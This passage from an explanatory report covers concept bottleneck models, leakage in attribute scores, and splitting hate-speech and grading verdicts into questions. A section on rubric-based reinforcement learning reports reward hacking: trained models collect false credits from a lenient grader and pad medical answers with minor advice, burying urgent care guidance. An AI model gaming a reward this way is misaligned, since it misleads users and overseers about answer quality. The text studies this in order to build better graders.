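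They also trained attribute models on labels from different sources, always using the same list of attributes. The three tasks were finding a particular red object among the shapes, predicting the gender recorded for each celebrity, and naming the bird species. In the table, the first number in each cell is the F1 score for the final prediction, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. The second is the area under the curve (AUC) for the attributes. AUC is normally the probability that a detector scores a random picture with the attribute higher than a random picture without it.

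| Model and source of attribute labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attribute model, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free model, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| *Language in a Bottle*, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Model trained on Grounding DINO's labels | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

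An AUC of 0.5 normally means guessing, and many of these detectors score below that, which would mean they rank pictures backwards. This is odd, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the gaps between the models are large. On faces, all three models with machine-made labels beat the standard model at the final prediction but are much worse at detecting the attributes. On birds, a developer who compared only the final scores would choose the label-free model over the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels, and would get far worse attributes.

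Accurate final predictions are weak evidence that the attributes are detected correctly, because training rewards any scores that help predict the outcome. In the face task, a "necktie" score that actually tracked gender would be more useful to the combining rule than one that tracked neckties. A weighted sum over dozens of attributes can also be right when several of them are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. In the linear models described earlier, the attribute names hardly matter. Tapli and colleagues found that terms from Roman law worked as well as random letters.

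### Labels assigned by species

Comparing a detector with human labels is only informative if the labels describe the picture, and in the bird collection they often don't. Koh and colleagues report that the online workers were not bird experts and that only one worker labelled each photograph. Some would call a belly red and others would call the same belly rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues used the majority vote within each species to reduce this noise. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph was labelled as having black wings. They then kept the 112 of 312 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

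Later researchers kept the procedure, partly because it improves results, as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes. But it also produces labels like "striped breast" for a bird photographed from behind, which a reviewer can't confirm or correct by looking at the photo.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the workers' original labels for about 82% of picture-attribute pairs. The figure rises only to 84% for the labels workers were most certain of, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. Some of it comes from hidden body parts, and some from differences within a species, such as between males and females. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible.

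A detector that reported only visible attributes would therefore score around 82% against the species-level labels, or a little higher if many of the mismatches are workers' mistakes. Attribute models commonly reach about 95%, which probably requires inferring hidden attributes from the species. A system that recognised the species and looked up its attributes in a table would score 100%.

The vote can also mislabel minorities within a species: if most photographs show males, the females are labeled with the males' plumage. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that this kind of voting can make a model less fair. Medical data can have a similar problem. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses chest x-rays whose findings are labeled positive, negative or uncertain, and it counts "uncertain" as absent. A detector trained on those labels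 learns to report uncertain findings as absent.

### Tests where the true attributes are known

Skirzyński and colleagues avoid unreliable labels by generating their own pictures. In one task, a program draws robots from a list of body parts, and a known formula determines whether each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The researchers can then change the attribute list or the labels and see exactly what goes wrong.

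A black-box network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A standard attribute model given the right list of attributes reached 84.5%, partly because its detector for knees did no better than chance. Replacing all its attribute scores with the true values raised its accuracy to 92.0%.

They then tried a list that annotators might write after seeing only some of the robots. The robots have ten types of foot, five pointed and five flat, but the training pictures showed only six, so the list named only those. With every attribute set to its true value, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. An unfamiliar foot matches none of the six listed types, so even correct attribute values don't show whether it is pointed.

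The label-free method did worse. With CLIP labelling the attributes, it classified 71.9% of the robots correctly, but accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to chance for two types, when the true values replaced the model's attribute scores. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no caused a similar drop, so the model had been relying on leakage, which is information in the scores beyond whether each attribute was present.

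Average accuracy across attributes can also mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two sources of corrections for the standard model, a language model that examined the picture and a simulated expert. Each was right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's produced 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every attribute, whereas the language model performed at about chance level on knees, the attribute that most often needed correcting.

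Small detection errors matter even more when every attribute has to be right. In a second task, the model checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, using 27 attributes, one for each row, column and block. If each detector is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a grid is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

The predicted share of grids with at least one error is 24% when each detector's error rate, ε, is 1%, and 56% when ε is 3%. The experiment gave similar results. Making the images blurrier lowered each detector's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but raised the share of grids with an error from a quarter to more than half.

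These artificial tasks are much simpler than reading an x-ray, so the percentages won't carry over to real systems, though the causes of failure probably will. Skirzyński and colleagues also found that, on two real collections, corrections lowered the accuracy of models with automatically generated attributes.

### Measuring each attribute

To check whether the attributes are right, a developer needs people to label individual pictures without knowing the outcome, and with the option to answer "not visible". Labelling a sample of pictures is enough for testing, even if labelling the whole training set would cost too much.

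The developer should report a separate result for each attribute. Raw accuracy is a poor measure because, if one bird in ten has a crest, a detector that always outputs "no crest" is right 90% of the time. Precision, recall and AUC reveal this failure. When Saralajew and colleagues trained two common designs on labels for individual photographs, the detectors were about 80% accurate, but their AUC was only 0.64 to 0.67.

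A check that takes less work can catch an unsuitable list of attributes before training. Tapli and colleagues use a vision-language model to score each picture against every attribute, convert the scores into shares p that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when a few attributes stand out and high when all of them fit about equally well, as tends to happen with random words. The check measures whether the list suits the pictures, so a suitable list would pass even if its detectors were faulty.

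It also matters which part of the picture a detector responds to. Saralajew and colleagues used detectors that worked from small patches, which let them trace each score to a location. When they trained these detectors on species-level labels, the strongest patch was near the correct body part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The detectors often used the head, which is a good clue to the species, to predict attributes of the rest of the bird. Training on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but tails and legs stayed below 10%.

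For models that use the whole picture, the developer can blur the body part an attribute describes and check whether the attribute's score falls. In the design that represents each attribute by a vector, this blurring lowered the attribute's probability by an average of 0.034, barely more than blurring a random area did. It also changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using that part of the picture to identify the bird. A user watching the attribute would have seen little sign of this.

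## Does splitting a verdict into questions make it more accurate?

Most of the attribute detectors described so far had to learn from pictures. For text, a language model can do the detector's job without further training. The developer writes one question per attribute, such as "Does this comment target a group of people?", and the model answers each question for each text. A rule then combines the answers into a verdict.

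Splitting a verdict into questions, instead of asking directly "Is this hate speech?", gives a reviewer a list of answers to check. Many developers also expect it to improve accuracy, because each question should be easier to answer than the whole. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a paper on a software library for building checklists, argues that yes-or-no questions avoid the subjectivity of scores on a scale.

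### Questions and rules

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, split the definitions of hate speech behind four collections of labelled texts. One collection, HateCheck, defines hate speech as abuse directed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. This gives two questions:

- Does the text target a protected group, or a person because of their membership in it?
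- Does the text convey abuse towards that target?

The verdict is "hate" only if both answers are yes. "All plumbers are crooks" is abusive, but plumbers are not a protected group, so the verdict is "not hate".

Another collection, Dynamic, needs a longer rule. The model decides whether the negative expression is intentional, whether it is aimed at a group that the definition covers, and which of six categories describes the conduct. The categories are animosity, derogation, dehumanisation, threats, support for hateful entities, and none of these. The rule is

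hate = intentional AND (support OR (covered group AND hostile conduct))

where hostile conduct means any of the first four categories. The "support" branch exists because praise for a hateful organisation counts as hate under this definition even if the text names no victims.

The researchers wrote these fixed rules from each collection's documentation before testing. A developer can instead learn the rule from labelled examples, usually as a decision tree. The tree checks one yes-or-no answer at a time, and each answer determines which one it checks next, until it reaches a verdict.

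### How errors combine

Suppose a rule requires two criteria, and the model recognises each one 90% of the time when it is present. If the errors are independent, the model recognises both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of true cases. Asking for the verdict directly would do better if the model then identified 90% of true cases. To match that 90% with separate questions, the model would have to recognise each criterion about 95% of the time, or about 97% if the rule required three.

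In return, the rule raises fewer false alarms. If the model wrongly marks each criterion as met 5% of the time, the rule flags only 0.25% of the texts that meet neither criterion. False alarms are more likely for texts that meet one criterion. For a text that is abusive but doesn't target a group, the chance is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%.

Rules that accept any one of several features have the opposite effect. If any of three features is enough, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the rule flags

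1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

of the texts that have none of them. But it rarely misses a text with several features. If all three are present and the model misses each one 10% of the time, it misses all three only once in a thousand texts.

Errors on different questions are rarely independent, since a sarcastic comment could mislead the model on all of them. The share of true cases that pass two required criteria ranges from 80%, if the errors never fall on the same texts, to 90%, if they always do. For the three alternative features, the false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The figures that assume independence are therefore close to the worst case, and overlapping errors would reduce accuracy less.

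### Ten questions and a decision tree

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, wrote ten yes-or-no questions based on the policies of international organisations and social media platforms. The questions cover

1. a protected target
2. derogatory or hostile content
3. slurs
4. dehumanisation
5. scapegoating
6. calls for discrimination or exclusion
7. threats or wishes of harm
8. incitement to violence
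9. whether the speaker endorses the message or is quoting or joking
10. whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked.

Some questions are much easier to check than others. Two readers will usually agree on whether a text contains a slur, but answering the tenth question is almost the same as giving the verdict.

The model answers each question in a separate request, so one answer can't influence another. Each request includes a short explanation of the question and a few worked examples. Girón and colleagues say the prompt never mentions or implies the final label, although it begins by telling the model that it is an expert in hate speech detection. A decision tree then learns to predict the label from the ten answers.

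The researchers tested eight language models on five collections of texts, comparing the checklist with asking the same model directly whether a text was hate speech. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked hateful texts above harmless ones. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the tree only on collections other than the one being tested. The checklist did better in 37 of 40 comparisons, and the three exceptions involved either the smallest model or a compressed version of a mid-sized one. With Mistral 24B, a mid-sized open model, the checklist raised AUC from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck.

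They also compared the checklist with fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself to predict the labels directly. The table shows the results for the two largest models. "Other collections" is the average AUC on the four collections that the system was not trained on.

| Model and training collection | Same collection: checklist | Same collection: fine-tuned | Other collections: checklist | Other collections: fine-tuned |
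|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| Mistral 24B, HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| Mistral 24B, Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 27B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 27B, HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 27B, Stormfront | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

On the collection used for training, the fine-tuned model beat the checklist in 23 of 24 comparisons across all eight models and tied in the other. But the checklist usually retained more of its performance on other collections. Girón and colleagues measured this by dividing each system's AUC on those collections by its AUC on the training collection, and the checklist had the higher ratio in 22 of 24 comparisons.

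However, a system can get a high ratio by scoring low on its own collection. The highest value in the study, 194%, belongs to a small fine-tuned network with an AUC of 0.149 on its own collection, which means it ranked most pairs of texts backwards. It also ranked most pairs backwards on the other collections, though fewer of them. The fine-tuned model had a higher AUC than the checklist in 16 of 24 comparisons on other collections. The checklist is a safer choice when the training data are narrow, as with HateXplain and Mistral 24B, but it isn't generally more accurate on unfamiliar text.

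The learned trees also differ from the definitions behind the questions. They relied most on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement, and very little on whether the text had a protected target, which most of the policies require. Girón and colleagues suggest that the target question is redundant because dehumanising language presupposes a target. That explanation is less convincing for threats, which people often make against individuals for reasons unrelated to any group.

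### The same definition, whole and in parts

Girón and colleagues gave the model no criteria when they asked for a verdict directly, so the checklist's advantage could have come from the information in its questions rather than from splitting the verdict. Paschalides and colleagues removed this difference in their main comparison by giving the model the same definition, rule and explanations of every question whether it had to give a verdict or answer the questions one by one.

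They tested ten models on identical texts. Six were structured decision models, which choose from a list of permitted answers and give each a score, without writing text. The best known is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. The others included a model trained to apply written moderation policies and two commercial language models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. They scored the models by macro-F1, a version of the F1 score that gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight. The table shows six of the models, with the direct score before the arrow and the split score after it.

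| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.826 → 0.843 | 0.691 → 0.682 | 0.738 → 0.729 | 0.960 → 0.957 |
| Laya | 0.655 → 0.534 | 0.695 → 0.732 | 0.733 → 0.775 | 0.701 → 0.690 |
| Decider | 0.586 → 0.552 | 0.801 → 0.707 | 0.677 → 0.706 | 0.730 → 0.390 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B | 0.479 → 0.534 | 0.220 → 0.578 | 0.416 → 0.456 | 0.483 → 0.411 |
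| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 → 0.851 | 0.691 → 0.627 | 0.677 → 0.622 | 0.974 → 0.950 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.682 → 0.683 | 0.776 → 0.720 | 0.976 → 0.978 |

On the first three collections, splitting the verdict significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11, and the other 13 were inconclusive. On HateCheck, it improved results in none of the 10 comparisons and worsened them in 3. Neither commercial model improved significantly on any collection. Both ran with their reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how splitting compares with letting a model reason before it answers.

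Splitting the verdict produced the largest gain for SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B, which was nearly useless when asked for the verdict directly. It labelled almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech hateful and scored 0.220, whereas labelling every comment harmless would have scored 0.431. Splitting the verdict corrected 1,255 false alarms. In 96% of these, the model classified the comment as abusive but not as targeting anyone's identity, so the gain came from requiring both criteria, as one would expect.

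The largest losses also come from requiring several criteria. Decider caught 76% of HateCheck's hateful texts when asked directly and 17% when the verdict was split. On Dynamic, the share of hateful texts Laya caught fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it answered that a hateful text was not intentional. These drops are much bigger than we would expect from the invented example. If a model answers one required question badly, accurate answers to the others can't compensate.

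Some of the gains may come from changing how readily a model labels text as "hate", rather than from better judgement. A developer can get the same effect by moving the threshold on the model's direct score. Paschalides and colleagues tested this with three models on three collections, using 200 labelled texts to choose each threshold. The adjusted direct classifier matched or beat the split version in eight of nine cases, and its advantage was significant in three. Only Laya on Measuring Hate Speech did significantly better with split questions. A developer who can label 200 texts would usually gain more from adjusting the threshold than from splitting the verdict.

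### Which questions do models answer well?

Accuracy varied widely between attributes. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, every decision model scored above 0.92 in macro-F1 at identifying which of seven groups a HateCheck text targeted or referred to. None scored above 0.70 at identifying whether abuse was aimed at a group in general or at an individual member. The best score on Dynamic's six categories of conduct was 0.538.

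Naming the group mostly requires reading what the text mentions, whereas telling animosity from derogation requires judging how hostile the text is. But the tasks also differ in other ways. HateCheck's texts are short, purpose-written test cases that mention each group about equally often. In Dynamic, three of the six conduct categories together make up less than 5% of the texts, and rare categories lower macro-F1. The gap therefore doesn't prove that conduct is harder to judge, but it does mean a moderator should not rely on the conduct label to decide which threats are urgent.

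None of the four collections has human labels for the targeting, abuse and intent questions that the rules use. The model's answers show which question led to a verdict, but not whether the model answered it correctly.

Written criteria don't reliably improve direct verdicts either. Paschalides and colleagues separately compared direct verdicts with and without the collection's definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but brought them significantly closer to the human labels in only 8 of 28 comparisons and moved them further away in another 8. A model that disagrees with the labels isn't always wrong, because the annotators may not have followed the written definition.

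### Why the two studies differ

The two studies share three collections of texts, so the texts alone can't explain the different results. The difference more likely comes from the direct question each study used for comparison. Girón and colleagues' direct prompt had no criteria or examples, while their checklist had ten criteria, worked examples for each, and a tree trained on labelled texts. Any of these could have improved accuracy. Paschalides and colleagues gave both versions the same information, so their comparison is a better test of splitting itself.

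Accuracy also depends on how the answers are combined. A tree trained on labelled texts can learn to ignore a question that the model answers badly. If Laya's answers about intent carried little information, a tree would rarely branch on them, but the fixed rule had to use them every time. However, the tree learns how annotators labelled texts rather than what the policy requires, so a platform that has to apply a written policy may prefer the fixed rule even if it is less accurate.

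The studies also use different metrics. AUC depends only on how a system ranks texts, so the checklist's gains can't come from labeling texts as hate more or less readily. Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, and five of the six gains in Paschalides and colleagues' study came mainly from fewer false alarms. Putting all ten of Girón and colleagues' questions, along with their examples, into the direct prompt would show how much of the checklist's advantage comes from asking the questions separately.

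### Grading answers against a rubric

Developers also split verdicts when they use language models to grade other models' answers. They give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, instead of asking how good the answer is. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for medical chatbots, uses rubrics that include criteria written by physicians.

The system that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied shows how the scoring works. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader gives each criterion a value g, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The score is

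(Σ w × g over desired criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over undesired criteria) ÷ Σ |w| over all criteria

In an invented example, a question about chest pain has three criteria. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" has weight 5, "asks about other symptoms" has weight 2, and "recommends an unnecessary drug" has weight −3. An answer that meets the first two criteria and doesn't recommend an unnecessary drug scores (5 + 2 + 3) ÷ 10 = 1. If the same answer doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance, it scores (0 + 2 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

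The score is easy to trace, but it depends on the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the vote on 92.1% of criteria, and the older, cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9%. Another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 61.9%, and in nearly all of the disagreements it had credited criteria that the answer did not meet. The three stronger models also made errors, each with a macro-F1 of about 0.8 when measured against human graders.

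### Separate criteria or one overall score

Controlled comparisons of checklists with overall judgements give mixed results. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight evaluator models with six ways of generating checklists. They had each model judge the same answers ten times without a checklist, then added one only where the judgements were inconsistent. When the models picked the better of two answers, this selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist method, and often improved accuracy. When they scored single answers from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination. The scoring test had only 250 answers, and the human experts who scored them often disagreed, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

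In essay grading, the effect of splitting can depend on the model. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' essay rankings with those of human graders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o reached 0.44 for overall quality. When it scored five criteria in separate requests, the values ranged from 0.36 to 0.50, and adding sample essays and more context raised them to between 0.47 and 0.55. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better on overall quality, at 0.58, than on any separate criterion. The human scores for the criteria came from a different set of annotations than the overall scores, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of splitting.

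What the grader splits can matter more than whether it splits at all. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models compare answers with a reference answer and say whether each was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang tried three main methods:

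- list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference
- judge the answer as a whole, considering correctness and completeness
- list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covers each one.

On ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that need several answers, GPT-4.1 was right 56.5% of the time when it listed the answer's claims, 72.0% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 93.3% when it listed the reference's claims. Listing the answer's claims identified only 16% of the incomplete answers, because every claim in an answer could be true while something important was missing. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims was at least as accurate as judging the answer as a whole for all four models tested.

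The best method also depended on the standard for a good answer. Zhang relabelled 60 answers and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. Against the new labels, checking the answer's claims was slightly more accurate than judging the answer as a whole, and checking the reference's claims was the least accurate. The methods differed by only a few answers, but the results illustrate why a developer has to decide whether completeness matters before choosing the questions.

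Separate scores have practical advantages. In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a competition for automatic graders, one team found that ties were a major source of error for graders that give a single overall score. It avoided ties by scoring about twenty criteria separately and adding up the results. Another team found that changing the order of the criteria altered scores far more than rerunning the grader did, so it averaged the scores from the original and reversed orders.

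Separate scores also let a developer see which criteria a grader handles badly. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that, on 91 of 103 criteria for student essays, a language model could replace one human rater without lowering agreement. A human rater was still the better choice for the other 12 criteria, which a single overall score would not have revealed.

Adding a second model as a check helps less than expected because models often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The models made many of the same errors whether they judged one criterion at a time or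 read the whole rubric at once. On criteria with graded levels, they also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so agreement between models is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

### Training a model on its rubric score

Rubric scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If some bad answers also score highly, training tends to make those more likely too.

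Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

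In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other. Many of these errors come from criteria that combine several requirements, so shorter criteria might prevent some of them.

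A better grader does not fix a rubric that omits important attributes. Even after a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Training on an incomplete rubric makes the problem worse by pushing the model to neglect whatever the rubric leaves out.

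The way the criteria are combined can also cause problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a language model on medical tasks with a reward that was a weighted sum of separate criteria. The researchers measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question) and appropriateness (the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training). Another language model scored both.

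| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the score is a weighted sum, an answer that lacks a decision can make up the lost points by including enough minor advice. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

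The researchers found the same weakness without any training, by editing the original model's answers. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and the answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the credit. The incentive follows from the multiplication rule for required criteria. If the criteria are independent, raising the chance of meeting one of them by a small amount raises the expected reward by that amount times

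(the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group)

Suppose three criteria together carry 30% of the weight. In a weighted sum with equal weights, each is always worth 10%. If they are scored as a group, a criterion is worth 30% when the answer is certain to meet the other two, but only 0.3% when the answer has a one-in-ten chance of meeting each of them, so an isolated piece of advice adds almost nothing to the score.

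Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone did not cause the loss. Even with the full method, the model scored well below the original model on appropriateness, although the original model's answers also met far fewer of each question's criteria.

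The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, compares the two ways of using a rubric that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) called explicit and implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the grader scores each criterion and a formula adds up the results, while in implicit aggregation the grader reads all the criteria and gives one score. After 200 training steps, explicit scoring led on the hard version of HealthBench, 56.2 to 50.5. But its answers had grown to about twice the length, and after adjusting for length it scored 3.8, compared with 31.9 for implicit scoring. One explanation in the report is that, when a grader gives a single score, extra points in an answer stop earning reward once they no longer change the overall assessment.

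With an overall score, however, the criteria are still written down, but nobody can see how the grader weighed them. Grouping the criteria keeps a readable formula for combining the groups, but in ProRubric the grader gives only one verdict per group, which doesn't show which criterion failed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes keeping separate scores and leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template to satisfy the list.

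The choice of formula seems to matter much less when no model is being trained to raise the score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only how the criteria were weighted and grouped, and found that this did not consistently make the grader more accurate. The harm from training also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who saw no rubric both preferred the original model's medical answers to those of the model trained on a weighted sum, but for creative and other writing they preferred the trained model almost every time.

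## Do the attributes carry the whole prediction?

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from the attribute scores alone, but a score can carry more information than the attribute's name suggests. The combining rule can use this extra information, known as leakage, and the explanation won't show it.

### How a score can carry extra information

In an invented example, a model scores each knee x-ray from 0 to 1 for bone spurs. When there is a spur, x-rays from a general hospital score 0.91 and x-rays from a specialist hospital score 0.93, because the two use different machines. A reader would take either score to mean that a spur is almost certainly present. But the second decimal also reveals which hospital took the x-ray. If the specialist hospital's patients tend to have worse arthritis, the combining rule can reduce errors by assigning a higher grade at 0.93 than at 0.91. Two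 patients with the same spur would then get different grades but the same explanation, "bone spur present".

Soft scores can encode the extra information because they can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a plain yes or no could not distinguish the two hospitals. Joint training encourages this encoding, because it will widen the gap between 0.91 and 0.93 if that makes the final grade more accurate. The effect is stronger when the attribute set is incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the information needed to determine the outcome, because other clues can then improve accuracy more.

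*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using attributes such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the attributes covers. During training, the model could learn to encode signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that score would then unknowingly change the information about spread too, which could make the new recommendation wrong.

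### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays using only one of the ten attributes at a time. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' recorded value of the same attribute, which gave root mean square errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the attribute. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten attributes. Their score for a single attribute must therefore have carried information about the grade that the attribute itself lacks. With independent training, the errors were 0.58 to 0.79, close to those for the recorded values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

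Leakage can occur in sequential training even though the detector is finished before the combining rule exists, so nothing in the detector's training rewards it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a model that had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every 4 and 5 had been removed from the data, so the correct value of both attributes was always "no", and a model relying on those values could only guess. The sequential model was right 69% of the time. A detector's score depends on how close an image comes to looking like a 4, so small differences between scores still reflect the shape of the digit.

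In another test, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent attributes were present, and each was present half the time. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of them. Knowing just those two allows at most 75% accuracy. They agree in half the cases, which settles the outcome, and in the other half the outcome depends on the third attribute, which can only be guessed. The model was right more than 90% of the time because its scores for the two labelled attributes also contained information about the third. Each score predicted the third attribute with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not fix this. The spare score captured the missing attribute in only some training runs, and the other two scores still contained information about it.

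Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how several scores can together encode hidden information. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so those two attributes can't distinguish them. But a detector could score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the combining rule could then tell them apart just by comparing the two scores.

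The experiments used the bird photographs and hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 attributes such as "severe fever". In the table, "all attributes" is the percentage of cases in which a model got every attribute right, and λ is the weight on attribute errors in joint training.

| Model | Birds: all attributes | Birds: species | Records: all attributes | Records: warning score |
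|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Soft scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Soft scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Yes-or-no values | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted in sequence | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for birds, the model almost never got all 112 attributes right but still identified 82.1% of the birds correctly. This doesn't prove leakage, since a few wrong attributes out of 112 may not matter. However, supplying the true attribute values made the jointly trained models less accurate. This is stronger evidence of leakage, because the true values lacked the extra information that the combining rule had learned to use.

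The model in the last row predicts the attributes one after another and uses each prediction to make the next, so it can learn that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. On birds, it got all of a bird's attributes right about as often as it got the species right, perhaps because it often identified the species and inferred the attributes from that.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the information in a score with the information in the true attribute. Their concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the outcome. For attribute i, with true value cᵢ, score ĉᵢ and outcome y, it is

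max(0, (I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)) ÷ H(y))

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain it is to begin with. Suppose that half of all patients have arthritis, which makes the entropy 1 bit. If knowing whether there is a spur removes 0.3 bits of that uncertainty and knowing the spur score removes 0.5 bits, the leakage is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero because it indicates a poor detector rather than leakage.

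Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other. For attributes i and j, it is

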